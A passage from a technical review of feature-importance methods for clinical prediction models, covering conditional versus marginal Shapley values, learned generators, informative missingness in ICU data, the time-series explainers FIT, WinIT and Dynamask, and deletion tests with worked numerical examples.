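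The same transfer of credit makes conditional Shapley values less sensitive to how training happened to split the weights. For a patient one standard deviation above average on both inputs, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 changed the marginal credits by the same amounts, but it changes the conditional credits only from 1 and 1 to 1.05 and 0.95.

Conditional permutation importance always gives an unused input a score of zero, because shuffling a value the model does not use cannot change its predictions. The objection to crediting unused inputs therefore applies to conditional Shapley values, not to conditional replacement in general.

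### Estimating the distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, added conditional replacement to Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that samples sets of features and normally uses marginal replacement. They tried four ways of estimating the distribution of the missing values:

- Treat all features as jointly normal, so that the means and covariances determine every conditional distribution.
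- Keep each feature's own distribution and use a normal model only for the dependence between features (a Gaussian copula).
- Take the missing values from real cases, weighted by how similar their known values are to those of the patient.
- Use the weighted cases when up to three features are known, and one of the first two methods otherwise.

The weight of a real case at a distance $D$ from the patient is $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the analyst chooses the bandwidth $\sigma$. In the linear example with an unused input, and with unlimited data, this method estimates the credit of $x_2$ as

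$$\hat\phi_2 = \frac{r\,b_1x_2}{2(1 + \sigma^2)}$$

A bandwidth of 0.1 gives 99% of the exact credit, a bandwidth of 1 gives half of it, and a very large bandwidth gives zero, the same as marginal replacement. But a narrow bandwidth uses few cases. For a patient two standard deviations below average, a bandwidth of 0.1 reduces 2,000 training cases to the equivalent of about 38. Every additional known feature makes close matches rarer, so the fourth method stops using real cases when more than three features are known.

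Aas and colleagues measured the average error of each method on simulated data with known conditional Shapley values. With ten skewed features and a stepwise outcome, the error was 1.18 for ordinary Kernel SHAP, 0.38 for the normal model, 0.31 for weighted cases and 0.20 for weighted cases combined with the normal model. TreeSHAP, a faster version for tree models that was meant to account for some of the dependence between features, also had an error of 1.18.

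The choice of rule can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group came out as the main reason for a higher risk under conditional replacement and for a lower risk under ordinary Kernel SHAP. The true conditional values are unknown, so this example shows how far the methods can disagree but not which is more accurate.

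### Learned generators

A generator is a model trained to draw missing values given the observed ones. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a simple version for one missing feature. The analyst trains a model to predict the feature from the others and measures the size of its errors on validation data. The substitute is the prediction plus a random error of that size. For a categorical feature, the analyst draws a category according to the model's predicted probabilities.

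*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves that a closely related sampler approaches the true conditional distribution as the data grow. The proof assumes that the size of the prediction errors does not depend on the other features, which is doubtful for many laboratory values. Creatinine, for example, varies by a few tenths of a mg/dL among patients with healthy kidneys but by several mg/dL in kidney failure. Adding an error of −2 from a patient with kidney failure to a predicted creatinine of 0.9 would give −1.1, so the sampler could produce impossible data, as ordinary shuffling does.

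More flexible generators learn the whole distribution. According to the same paper, one type, normalising flows, is theoretically sound but needs too much training data to be practical. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses forests instead and lets the user set how strictly to condition on the other features. Burk and colleagues include such a forest in their software and show that it can handle numerical and categorical features together. For time series, FIT and WinIT use generators that predict a patient's values from earlier ones.

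In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye and colleagues propose two ways to compute Shapley values. One trains a generator to fill in any set of missing features. The other trains a model to estimate the expected prediction directly from the known features, so it needs no substitute values.

Errors in the generator affect the score the same way coarse groups do. If the prediction of $X_1$ explains 80% of its variance when the other inputs could explain 90%, the score in the two-input model is 0.4 instead of about 0.2. The problem is worst when the true score is close to zero. If the formula for mean pressure holds exactly, the other two pressures determine the systolic pressure, and its conditional permutation score should be zero. But if the generator's root-mean-square error is 5 mmHg, a quarter of the systolic pressure's standard deviation, a linear model with a weight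 of 1 on the rescaled pressure would give a score of 0.125, all of it due to the generator's error.

An analyst can check a generator by hiding known values and comparing them with its draws and their spread. Few tools report how uncertain the resulting importance scores are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that neither of two common packages provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional Shapley importance, and proposes a method for calculating them.

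### Explaining the model or the data

Papers in this debate often call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". The labels are easy to mix up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas and colleagues under interventional methods, although their method uses conditional replacement.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. Their main example has two binary inputs that are always equal, each with a 50% chance of being 1, and a model that returns $x_1$. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional replacement splits this difference equally, giving each input 0.25, even though the model never reads $x_2$.

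Their argument separates a patient's blood pressure from the number in the model's input field. Someone could type a different number into that field without changing the patient or the other fields. To find out what the number in one field does to the output, the analyst should keep it fixed and average over the usual values of the others, without conditioning on it:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

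The $do$ means that someone sets the inputs $S$ to these values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. It requires only that the inputs cause the output, so we don't need to know how the features cause one another in the body.

Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), also object to crediting unused inputs and add that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Chen and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Najmi propose a rule that an input must receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's original axioms do not imply this rule, because the axioms apply to the expected prediction $v$, which can depend on an input that the model ignores. Aas and colleagues write that crediting a feature with no influence on the prediction would be "very odd", although their own method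 can do so.

Frye and colleagues defend explanations that use only realistic data. With exact conditional replacement, the scores depend only on the model's behaviour on patients who could exist. The two models that agreed on every real case, $X_1$ and $X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)^2$, therefore get the same Shapley values, with the credit split equally between the inputs. Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. The scores aren't affected by arbitrary behaviour on impossible records, but they can't show that the first model ignores $X_2$ or that a wrong value of $X_2$ would ruin the second model's predictions.

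Each group found its preferred rule more accurate, but the experiments can't settle the dispute because each group measured errors against the values its own rule defines as correct. Aas and colleagues used the true conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used each input's weight times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

Chen and colleagues hold that marginal replacement is right for explaining a model and conditional replacement for explaining the data. Kumar and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that both choices cause serious problems. Conditional replacement requires a further model of how the features are related, and marginal replacement evaluates the model on inputs unlike its training data. These positions are compatible, because knowing which question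 to ask does not make the answer easy to estimate.

Recent papers disagree about which replacement to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) largely agrees with Chen and colleagues, recommending marginal replacement for debugging and conditional replacement for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional replacement the standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, however, notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default. Many users therefore get marginal scores without choosing them.

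Marginal replacement may produce explanations that are easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of it as the clearest. That variant draws every missing value independently, so its records are even less realistic than those from ordinary marginal replacement. The result concerns how clear the explanations seemed, not how accurate they were.

Another option is to split the Shapley value and report both parts. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the model's use of a feature from the feature's dependence on others. In the linear formula, these parts are $b_1x_1$ and the term with $r$. For the arterial line and the cuff, a report could show that the model takes all 2 points from the arterial line, and that 0.95 of them would go to the cuff if credit were assigned according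 to the information each feature carries.

### Auditing a protected or faulty input

An auditor who wants to know whether a mortality model uses its ethnicity column needs a score that is zero when the model ignores the column, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. Suppose the model's output is a single laboratory value that has a correlation of 0.3 with a numerical code for ethnicity. Conditional replacement gives ethnicity a credit of 0.15 per standard deviation, even though the model doesn't use it. The auditor could then wrongly accuse the developer of using ethnicity.

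If the developer has removed the column, the conditional credit of 0.15 is a useful warning that another feature may stand in for it. The credit does not show whether the laboratory value is a legitimate sign of illness or an unfair proxy. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

The case for marginal replacement is weaker when the developer may be hiding something, as with the unfair algorithm that appears fair under SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that the same trick also works against two common measures of explanation quality that rely on changing inputs. Conditional replacement would avoid most of the unrealistic records the trick depends on, which supports the position of Frye and colleagues.

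A hospital may also have only a supplier's predictions and no way to run the model on altered records. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this situation and acknowledges that the method can only be true to the data. Such a method could show that predictions vary with ethnicity, but not that the model uses the ethnicity column.

For a faulty input, the replacement should imitate the fault. In the two-input model at a correlation of 0.95, the rise in squared error depends on what goes wrong with $X_1$:

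| What happens to $X_1$ | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Software mixes up readings between patients | 2 |
| The sensor always returns the average | 1 |
| Software draws a plausible value given $X_2$ | 0.195 |
| Software fills in the best prediction from $X_2$ | 0.0975 |

Ordinary permutation importance measures the damage in the first row. Conditional permutation would make the same fault look one-tenth as harmful. The usual objection to impossible records doesn't apply here, because a broken sensor does produce them.

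### Looking for markers of disease

Researchers looking for markers want to learn about the disease rather than which of two near-duplicate features a model used. Janzing and colleagues' argument is less relevant for this purpose because they make no claim about causal relations outside the computer. But conditional permutation and conditional Shapley values can lead researchers to choose different markers.

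Debeer and Strobl give the example of a company that has two new screening tests but can use only one. If the test will be used alone, the company should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease. If it will supplement an established test, the company should choose the one that adds more to that test. Conditional permutation suits the choice of a supplementary test, but using it to choose a standalone test could lead the company to reject an excellent one merely because it overlaps with another test in the data.

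*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that the extra importance of correlated features is a bias in some applications and a benefit in others. In genetic studies, for example, markers close to a disease-causing variant often correlate with it, so a cluster of high scores may help researchers find the variant.

Conditional Shapley values also spread credit across related markers, which helped Chen and colleagues recover the genes behind a simulated drug response when the model was a lasso. Marginal replacement worked about as well when they switched to an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so spreads the weights during training. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Researchers who can choose the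 model may not need conditional replacement.

Spreading credit also rewards features that carry no information of their own. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome. For example, an infection might cause inflammation, which causes organ damage, which raises the risk of death. If $X_1$ has a variance of 1 and each later step adds noise with a variance of 1, $X_3$ alone explains 3 units of variance in the outcome, as much as all three features together. The Shapley values are nevertheless 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. A developer who wants the smallest sufficient panel needs only $X_3$, although a doctor may value $X_1$ and $X_2$ as early warnings.

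Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to share credit, with causes entering before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes them for measuring gene importance. Suppose a gene $x_2$ affects risk only through an inflammation marker $x_1$, and the model uses only the marker. If the gene enters first, it receives $r b_1x_2$, twice its ordinary conditional credit, because it gets all the credit for what it reveals about the marker. If the marker enters first, the gene receives nothing. The score therefore depends on a causal order that the researcher must justify with evidence from outside the data.

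## Correlation over time and informative missingness

In a patient's time series, the best substitute for a missing value is often the same variable an hour earlier or later. Heart rate in hour 12 is usually more closely correlated with heart rate in hours 11 and 13 than with any other variable in hour 12. Removing one variable's value at a single hour can therefore have little effect, even if no two variables are related.

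### Neighbouring hours

The simplest model of this overlap is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus new noise:

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Values one hour apart have a correlation of $\rho$, and values $k$ hours apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. If $x_t$ is missing, the best prediction from its two neighbours is

$$\hat x_t = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_{t-1} + x_{t+1})$$

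and the share of its variance that they cannot explain is $(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$. With an hourly correlation of 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, this share is $0.19/1.81 = 0.105$. The neighbours recover about 90% of the variance. In a linear model, the LOCO score of the cell is then about a tenth of its squared weight, close to what each of two inputs received at a correlation of 0.95.

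Removing a longer stretch takes away more of the information about each hour in it:

| Consecutive hours removed | Variance of the middle hour that the remaining hours cannot explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 11 | 56% |
| 23 | 85% |

The first and last hours of a record have only one neighbour each, which leaves 19% of their variance unexplained. If a linear model gives every hour the same weight, the LOCO scores for these two hours will be almost twice as high as the rest. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that the model relies mainly on the admission readings and the latest ones.

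Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026) measured such correlations in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, using the first 48 hours of heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure from 26,167 MIMIC-IV stays. Heart rates measured three hours apart still had a correlation of at least 0.8, compared with $0.9^3 = 0.73$ in the illustration. Part of this correlation probably comes from lasting differences between patients, since some have a fast heart rate throughout their stay.

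Poette and colleagues also hid known values and tested ways of recovering them. When four consecutive hours were missing, linear interpolation between the surrounding values had an average error of 0.31 standard deviations for heart rate and 0.57 for respiratory rate. Correlations between different vital signs were low, but the four signs did not include near-duplicates such as systolic and mean pressure. Recovery was worse at the extremes. For mean pressures below 65 mmHg, where a missing value matters most, linear interpolation had a root-mean-square error of 16.5 mmHg.

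### Values carried forward

Laboratory results overlap even more, because most hourly grids carry each result forward until the next one. If a hospital measures creatinine every twelve hours, each result fills twelve cells with the same number. Because these cells are exact copies, LOCO and conditional replacement give each one a score of zero, however important creatinine is.

Masking with a constant gives a different answer, which depends on how the model spreads its weight across the cells. Suppose a linear model spreads a total weight of 1 equally over the twelve hourly creatinine cells, and creatinine is three standard deviations above average in all of them. Setting one cell to the average changes the prediction by 0.25, while setting all twelve changes it by 3. If the model put all its weight on the latest cell, masking that cell alone would change the prediction by 3. Masking a single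 cell also creates an impossible record, with one hour of normal kidney function in the middle of kidney failure.

The twelve cells represent one measurement, so it makes more sense to remove them together. One way is to replace all twelve with the previous result, which produces the record that would exist if nobody had repeated the test. But this also removes the evidence that a doctor ordered the test, which can itself be informative.

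### Informative missingness

Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class four of a standard physical-health scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class one, the healthiest. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern after surgery. On the seventh day, the odds of a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were six times as high in patients who developed infections as in those who did not.

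The timing of a test can be informative too. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) explains that hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at another time may mean that someone was worried about the patient. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020) cites a study in which, for many common tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did.

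Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, recorded only whether each of 36 laboratory values was present or missing in MIMIC-III. A logistic regression on these indicators alone predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUC of 0.68. Sicker patients had fewer missing values. Adding the indicators to the laboratory results raised the AUC by at most 0.04, so the results already contain much of the same information.

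*Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) tested an early-warning model whose only other inputs were age and five vital signs. Adding a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests raised the model's AUC from 0.831 to 0.849. Filling gaps with averages or with values predicted from other variables lowered performance compared with filling in a normal value. Averages and predicted values can hide the fact that nobody thought the test was necessary.

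Removing a laboratory result can therefore mean several things. Suppose half of all patients have no lactate test, 30% have a normal result and 20% have a high one. A model gives these groups risks of death of 8%, 12% and 30%. For a patient with a high lactate, the score depends on what the analyst removes:

| Assumption after removal | Predicted risk | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors ordered the test and the result was normal | 12% | 18 points |
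| Nobody ordered the test | 8% | 22 points |
| Nothing is known about the test or its result | 13.6% | 16.4 points |

Changing a test result to normal removes the information in its value but keeps the information that a doctor wanted the test. Deleting the measurement removes both. If a patient's lactate is already normal, changing it to normal has no effect, but deleting the measurement lowers the predicted risk by 4 points.

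The difference between deleting a measurement and replacing it with an unremarkable one matters even if the model has no separate indicators for missing values. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) prepared an hourly MIMIC-III grid in which they filled missing vital signs with the average and carried laboratory values forward. Masking a heart rate with the average in such a grid deletes the measurement, because the masked value looks exactly like one that nobody recorded. A creatinine masked with the average looks like a new, unremarkable result.

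Deleting tests one at a time can also produce unusual patterns of orders. Sharafoddini and colleagues found seven groups of tests whose missingness indicators had correlations of at least 0.95, because laboratories run them together. Urea and creatinine formed one such group, so a record with urea but no creatinine would be unusual whatever the values were.

### FIT

Tonekaboni and colleagues built their grid to test Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which scores the new values in each hour by how well they explain the change in the model's prediction since the previous hour. The score for a set of variables $S$ at time $t$ is

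$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to time $t$, and $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the total change in the prediction since the previous hour, and the second is the part still unexplained when only the new values of $S$ are known.

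The calculation needs a generator, a recurrent network trained to predict the distribution of the next hour's values from the past. Then, for each hour:

1. Compute the model's predictions with and without the new hour.
2. Keep the new values of $S$ and draw all the other new values from the generator, given the past and $S$.
3. Run the model on each completed record and average the predictions.
4. Compute the two divergences and subtract the second from the first.

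Suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 30%. The total divergence between the two predictions is 0.154. With only the new lactate, the prediction is 25%, which leaves a divergence of 0.006 from the final prediction and gives lactate a score of 0.147. With only the new heart rate, the prediction is 12% and the score is 0.039. With only the new temperature, the prediction falls to 8% and the score is −0.052, because the prediction moves away from the final 30%.

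FIT handles dependence between variables in the same hour by using a generator with a full-covariance normal distribution, so a low systolic pressure leads it to draw a low mean pressure as well. But FIT keeps one variable and removes the others, so redundancy raises scores instead of lowering them. If the systolic and mean pressures fall together, either one alone nearly reproduces the new prediction, and both receive almost the full score. LOCO would give both a score close to zero. As with conditional Shapley values, a variable the model ignores can also receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses.

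FIT uses past values to fill in present ones but scores each value only by its effect on the prediction in the same hour. If a drop in blood pressure raises the predicted risk three hours later, FIT gives it no credit for that rise. If a patient's predicted risk stays at 60% for ten hours, the first term of the score is zero and no variable can have a positive score in those hours, even if persistently low blood pressure is keeping the risk high. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest extending FIT to delayed effects with a generator that covers several hours.

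The generator is also poorly suited to carried-forward values, because a laboratory value usually repeats exactly and occasionally jumps, a pattern that a normal distribution cannot reproduce well. The quality of the generator matters, since a version of FIT that carried the last value forward did much worse on simulated data.

FIT can score a group of variables together, which would help with near-duplicates if they were placed in the same group. Tonekaboni and colleagues formed groups from rank correlations in MIMIC-III, but these groups separated mean blood pressure from systolic and diastolic pressure, prothrombin time from INR, and urea from creatinine. A clinician would have grouped the variables in each of these sets together, so an analyst should check automatic groups before using them.

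### WinIT

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, propose WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), which also counts delayed effects. They point out that removing a single value does not isolate its effect, because later values of the same variable carry much of the same information. WinIT therefore removes a variable from hour $a$ up to the hour $b$ of the prediction, and compares this with removing it from hour $a+1$:

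$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i(S)_a^b$ is the size of the change in the prediction at $b$ when the values of $S$ from $a$ to $b$ are unknown. If $a = b$, there is nothing to subtract. The final score for hour $a$ is the average over the predictions in a window of $N$ hours, or fewer near the end of the record:

$$\bar I(S,a) = \frac{I(S,a,a) + I(S,a,a+1) + \cdots + I(S,a,a+n-1)}{n}, \qquad n = \min(N,\; T-a+1)$$

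where $T$ is the last hour. For each starting hour $a$, the procedure works as follows:

1. Use the record before $a$ to generate substitute values for the variable from $a$ to each $b$ in the window.
2. Put them into the record, leave all other variables unchanged, and compute the prediction at $b$.
3. Average over several draws and record the change from the original prediction.
4. Subtract the change caused by removing the variable from $a+1$ onwards, and average the differences over $b$.

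This works well for carried-forward values. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2 mmol/L until a test in hour 10 gives 6, and the grid repeats the 6 until hour 21. For the prediction in hour 14, removing hours 11 to 14 leaves the 6 in hour 10. A good generator will draw values near 6, so the predicted risk may change by only 1 point. Removing hours 10 to 14 leaves only the old value of 2, so the generated values will be much lower and the risk may change by 15 points. The 14-point difference is attributed to hour 10, when the test took place.

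The window limits how long this credit lasts. With $N = 10$, the setting in Leung and colleagues' main experiments, only hours 11 to 20 can receive credit for the prediction in hour 20. The generator still has the lactate result from hour 10, so lactate receives almost no credit for that prediction.

Averaging also affects comparisons between hours. A value that changes only one of the ten later predictions in its window, by 5 points, scores 0.5. A value in the last hour that changes the prediction by 5 points scores 5, because there is only one prediction to average. A doctor who asks why an alarm went off in hour 14 needs the separate scores for $b = 14$, since the average includes predictions that have not been made yet.

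WinIT does not account for dependence between variables in the same hour, because Leung and colleagues' generator uses only past data. If a stable patient suddenly goes into shock, the generator may draw a normal systolic pressure that contradicts the low mean pressure, as masking with the average does. Two near-duplicate pressures can also each score low because the other remains in the record. The formula allows an analyst to remove them together, but Leung and colleagues removed one variable at a time in all their experiments.

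### Dynamask

FIT and WinIT test each variable and hour separately. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead optimise a mask over the patient's whole record. Their method, Dynamask, assigns each cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means important. It leaves important cells unchanged and blurs the others, for example by moving them towards the variable's average over nearby hours:

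$$\tilde x_{t,i} = \mu_{t,i} + m_{t,i}\,(x_{t,i} - \mu_{t,i})$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the recorded value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and $\mu_{t,i}$ is that variable's average from $W$ hours before $t$ to $W$ hours after.

The method then looks for the mask that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M)$$

The error term $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the prediction on the blurred record is from the original prediction. The area term $\mathcal{L}_a$ penalises departures from a mask in which a chosen share $a$ of the cells have the value 1 and the rest have 0. The last term adds up the jumps in each variable's mask from one hour to the next, which favours smooth masks.

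The optimisation has four steps:

1. Set every cell of the mask to 0.5.
2. Blur the record according to the mask and run the model on it.
3. Adjust the mask in the direction that lowers the total loss.
4. Repeat, typically 1,000 times, while increasing the weight of the area term so that the values end up close to 0 or 1.

For MIMIC-III, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a variant that searches for the cells that change the prediction most when blurred. The formula they give for this variant has no smoothness term.

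Optimising all cells together can detect effects that single removals miss, such as a prediction that changes only when a whole stretch of heart rates is blurred. But if a model uses the difference between two inputs that rise together by the same amount, blurring both leaves the prediction unchanged. The original version of Dynamask can then treat both as unimportant, even though blurring either one alone would change the prediction.

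Blurring removes little information when values persist. In the illustrative series with an hourly correlation of 0.9, the average of three consecutive hours still explains 95% of the variance of the middle hour. Carried-forward values are a more serious problem. If a single potassium result is carried forward through the whole record, its average over any window is the same number, so blurring has no effect. The area term then pushes its mask values towards zero, however much the model relies on potassium. Dynamask is better at detecting changes in a patient's condition than at detecting levels that stay abnormal throughout.

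Dynamask blurs each variable without regard to the others, so it can smooth out a sudden fall in systolic pressure while the mean pressure still shows it. The three methods therefore cover different parts of the problem:

| Method | Substitute values | Dependence across time | Dependence across variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | generated from the past and the variable it keeps | uses the past, but misses delayed effects | handled within the same hour |
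| WinIT | generated from the past | handled up to the length of the window | current values of other variables ignored |
| Dynamask | the variable's own values at nearby hours | blurs long stretches together, but misses constant levels | each variable blurred separately |

None of them separates the value of a laboratory result from the decision to order the test. Their MIMIC-III experiments used Tonekaboni and colleagues' preprocessing, which includes all three blood pressures and both prothrombin time and INR.

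### Predictions every five minutes

These difficulties increase when a model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) tested 14 explanation methods on such a model, including FIT and Dynamask but not WinIT, using data from HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database. Every five minutes, the model predicted whether circulatory failure would begin within the next 12 hours. Each record had 231 variables and 2,016 time steps over seven days, or 465,696 cells.

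The model was a small transformer that used only current and past values and had a test AUC of 0.97. Yadav and Subbian then chose two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. For methods that explain one prediction at a time, they compared the attributions at two consecutive time steps during a period of failure and judged the results by eye.

They describe two ways the methods fail. The first affects methods that produce a separate attribution for every prediction, including SHAP variants, integrated gradients, masking and permutation. For one patient and a single outcome, these methods produce about 940 million scores, with no agreed way to combine them. The attributions also changed considerably within five minutes, although the patient's condition probably did not. Methods based on gradients, which measure how the prediction responds to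 small changes in the inputs, assigned most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones.

Methods that removed one cell at a time produced maps that looked like random noise. Autocorrelation may be part of the reason. If values an hour apart have a correlation of 0.9 and the series is first-order autoregressive, values five minutes apart have a correlation of about 0.99. A cell's two neighbours then explain more than 99% of its variance. A model gains little from relying on any particular cell, so the way it divides weight among them can be close to arbitrary.

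Yadav and Subbian also found that some masking and permutation methods assigned importance to values recorded after the prediction. A model that uses only current and past values cannot respond to later ones, so these scores probably come from a fault in the software or in how it combined predictions.

The second problem is a lack of smoothness over time. FIT's scores changed abruptly, which Yadav and Subbian attribute to its focus on changes between individual time steps. Temporal integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for time series, concentrated its scores on one or two variables. RETAIN, a network with built-in attention weights, gave smoother scores, but they stayed within a narrow range and rose mainly after failure had begun.

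Yadav and Subbian propose learned masks as a solution, either from Dynamask or from ExtremalMask, a related method that also learns how to alter the masked values. For both patients, these masks varied less over time and gave higher scores shortly before failure began. They suggest adding constraints, such as keeping the altered records realistic, and recommend such explanations for developing and debugging models, not for bedside decisions.

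The evidence for this solution is limited. Dynamask's loss can penalise jumps over time, so a smooth mask partly reflects that penalty. Importance can also change abruptly for good reason, such as when a new lactate result arrives. Yadav and Subbian did not test whether removing the highlighted cells changed the predictions more than removing other cells.

The model was built to predict the start of circulatory failure in patients who did not already have it, but the compared attributions came from periods when failure was under way. If training excluded such periods, the model's predictions there may be unreliable, and unstable attributions would be less surprising. Repeating the comparison in the hours before failure, with many more patients, would show whether attributions are also unstable for the predictions the model was built to make.

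## Deletion tests on ICU records

Yadav and Subbian judged attributions by eye, which cannot show whether the highlighted cells affect a model's predictions. A deletion test checks this by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction or the accuracy changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a better ranking.

However, a deletion test can go wrong in all the ways that a removal score can. The analyst must again choose replacements for the removed values, near-duplicates may still supply the same information, and the altered record may describe an impossible patient. The test also favours methods that use the same replacement rule as it does.

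### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the analyst removes the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only those inputs. If $R_k$ is the share $k$ of the inputs that a method ranks highest, then

$$\text{comp}(k) = f(x) - f(x_{-R_k}), \qquad \text{suff}(k) = f(x) - f(x_{R_k})$$

where $x_{-R_k}$ is the record without those inputs and $x_{R_k}$ is the record with nothing else. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average comprehensiveness over $m$ different shares:

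$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{comp}(k_j)$$

Suppose a model starts from a 14% risk of death and adds 8 percentage points for a patient's low systolic pressure, 8 for low mean pressure, 6 for high lactate and 4 for fever, for a total of 40%. Replacing an input with its average removes those points. Method A ranks the inputs in the order systolic pressure, mean pressure, lactate, temperature. Method B ranks them in the order lactate, temperature, systolic pressure, mean pressure.

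| Share of inputs | A: comprehensiveness | A: sufficiency | B: comprehensiveness | B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| 50% | 16 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 75% | 22 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Average | 15.3 (AOPC) | 10.7 | 11.3 (AOPC) | 14.7 |

Method A does better on both measures. The two measures contain the same information here because they always add up to 26 points. Their sum is fixed for any additive model when the stand-ins are constants.

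It stops holding when the replacement rule uses the remaining inputs. Suppose systolic and mean pressure each determine the other, and the analyst uses conditional replacement. Removing systolic pressure now changes nothing, so method A's comprehensiveness at 25% falls from 8 to 0. Its sufficiency improves from 18 to 10, because systolic pressure alone restores the mean pressure. Method B's scores stay at 6 and 20. B is now better by comprehensiveness and A by sufficiency, although neither method's ranking of the inputs has changed.

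At 50%, A has removed both pressures and its comprehensiveness is back at 16. B still has one of the two pressures left at 75%, so its comprehensiveness is 10 instead of 18. Under conditional replacement, the result depends on how closely a method ranks near-duplicates. A test that removes only the top few percent of cells may not reach the second member of a pair.

### Why matching the test's rule helps

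In a linear model, replacing a set $R$ of inputs with the values $c_i$ changes the prediction by

$$\sum_{i \in R} w_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

Ranking the inputs by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ makes this fall as large as possible at every share of inputs removed. This quantity is the score each input gets when it alone is removed under the test's own rule, so a method that uses other stand-in values can at best match that ranking.

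Suppose a patient's lactate has been high for hours and their heart rate has just jumped. The model adds 5 points of risk for each mmol/L of lactate and 0.2 points for each beat per minute of heart rate.

| | Lactate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 4 mmol/L | 120 per minute |
| Population average | 2 mmol/L | 85 per minute |
| Value an hour earlier | 4 mmol/L | 80 per minute |
| Effect of replacing it with the average | 10 points | 7 points |
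| Effect of replacing it with the earlier value | 0 points | 8 points |

A method that replaces values with the average ranks lactate first, and a method that compares each value with the previous hour's ranks heart rate first. Each method scores better than the other in a deletion test that uses the same baseline it does. Both describe the model correctly, since the first measures the effect of a value being far from normal and the second measures the effect of its latest change. A deletion test can show which method better measures the effect being tested, but not which effect a doctor should look at.

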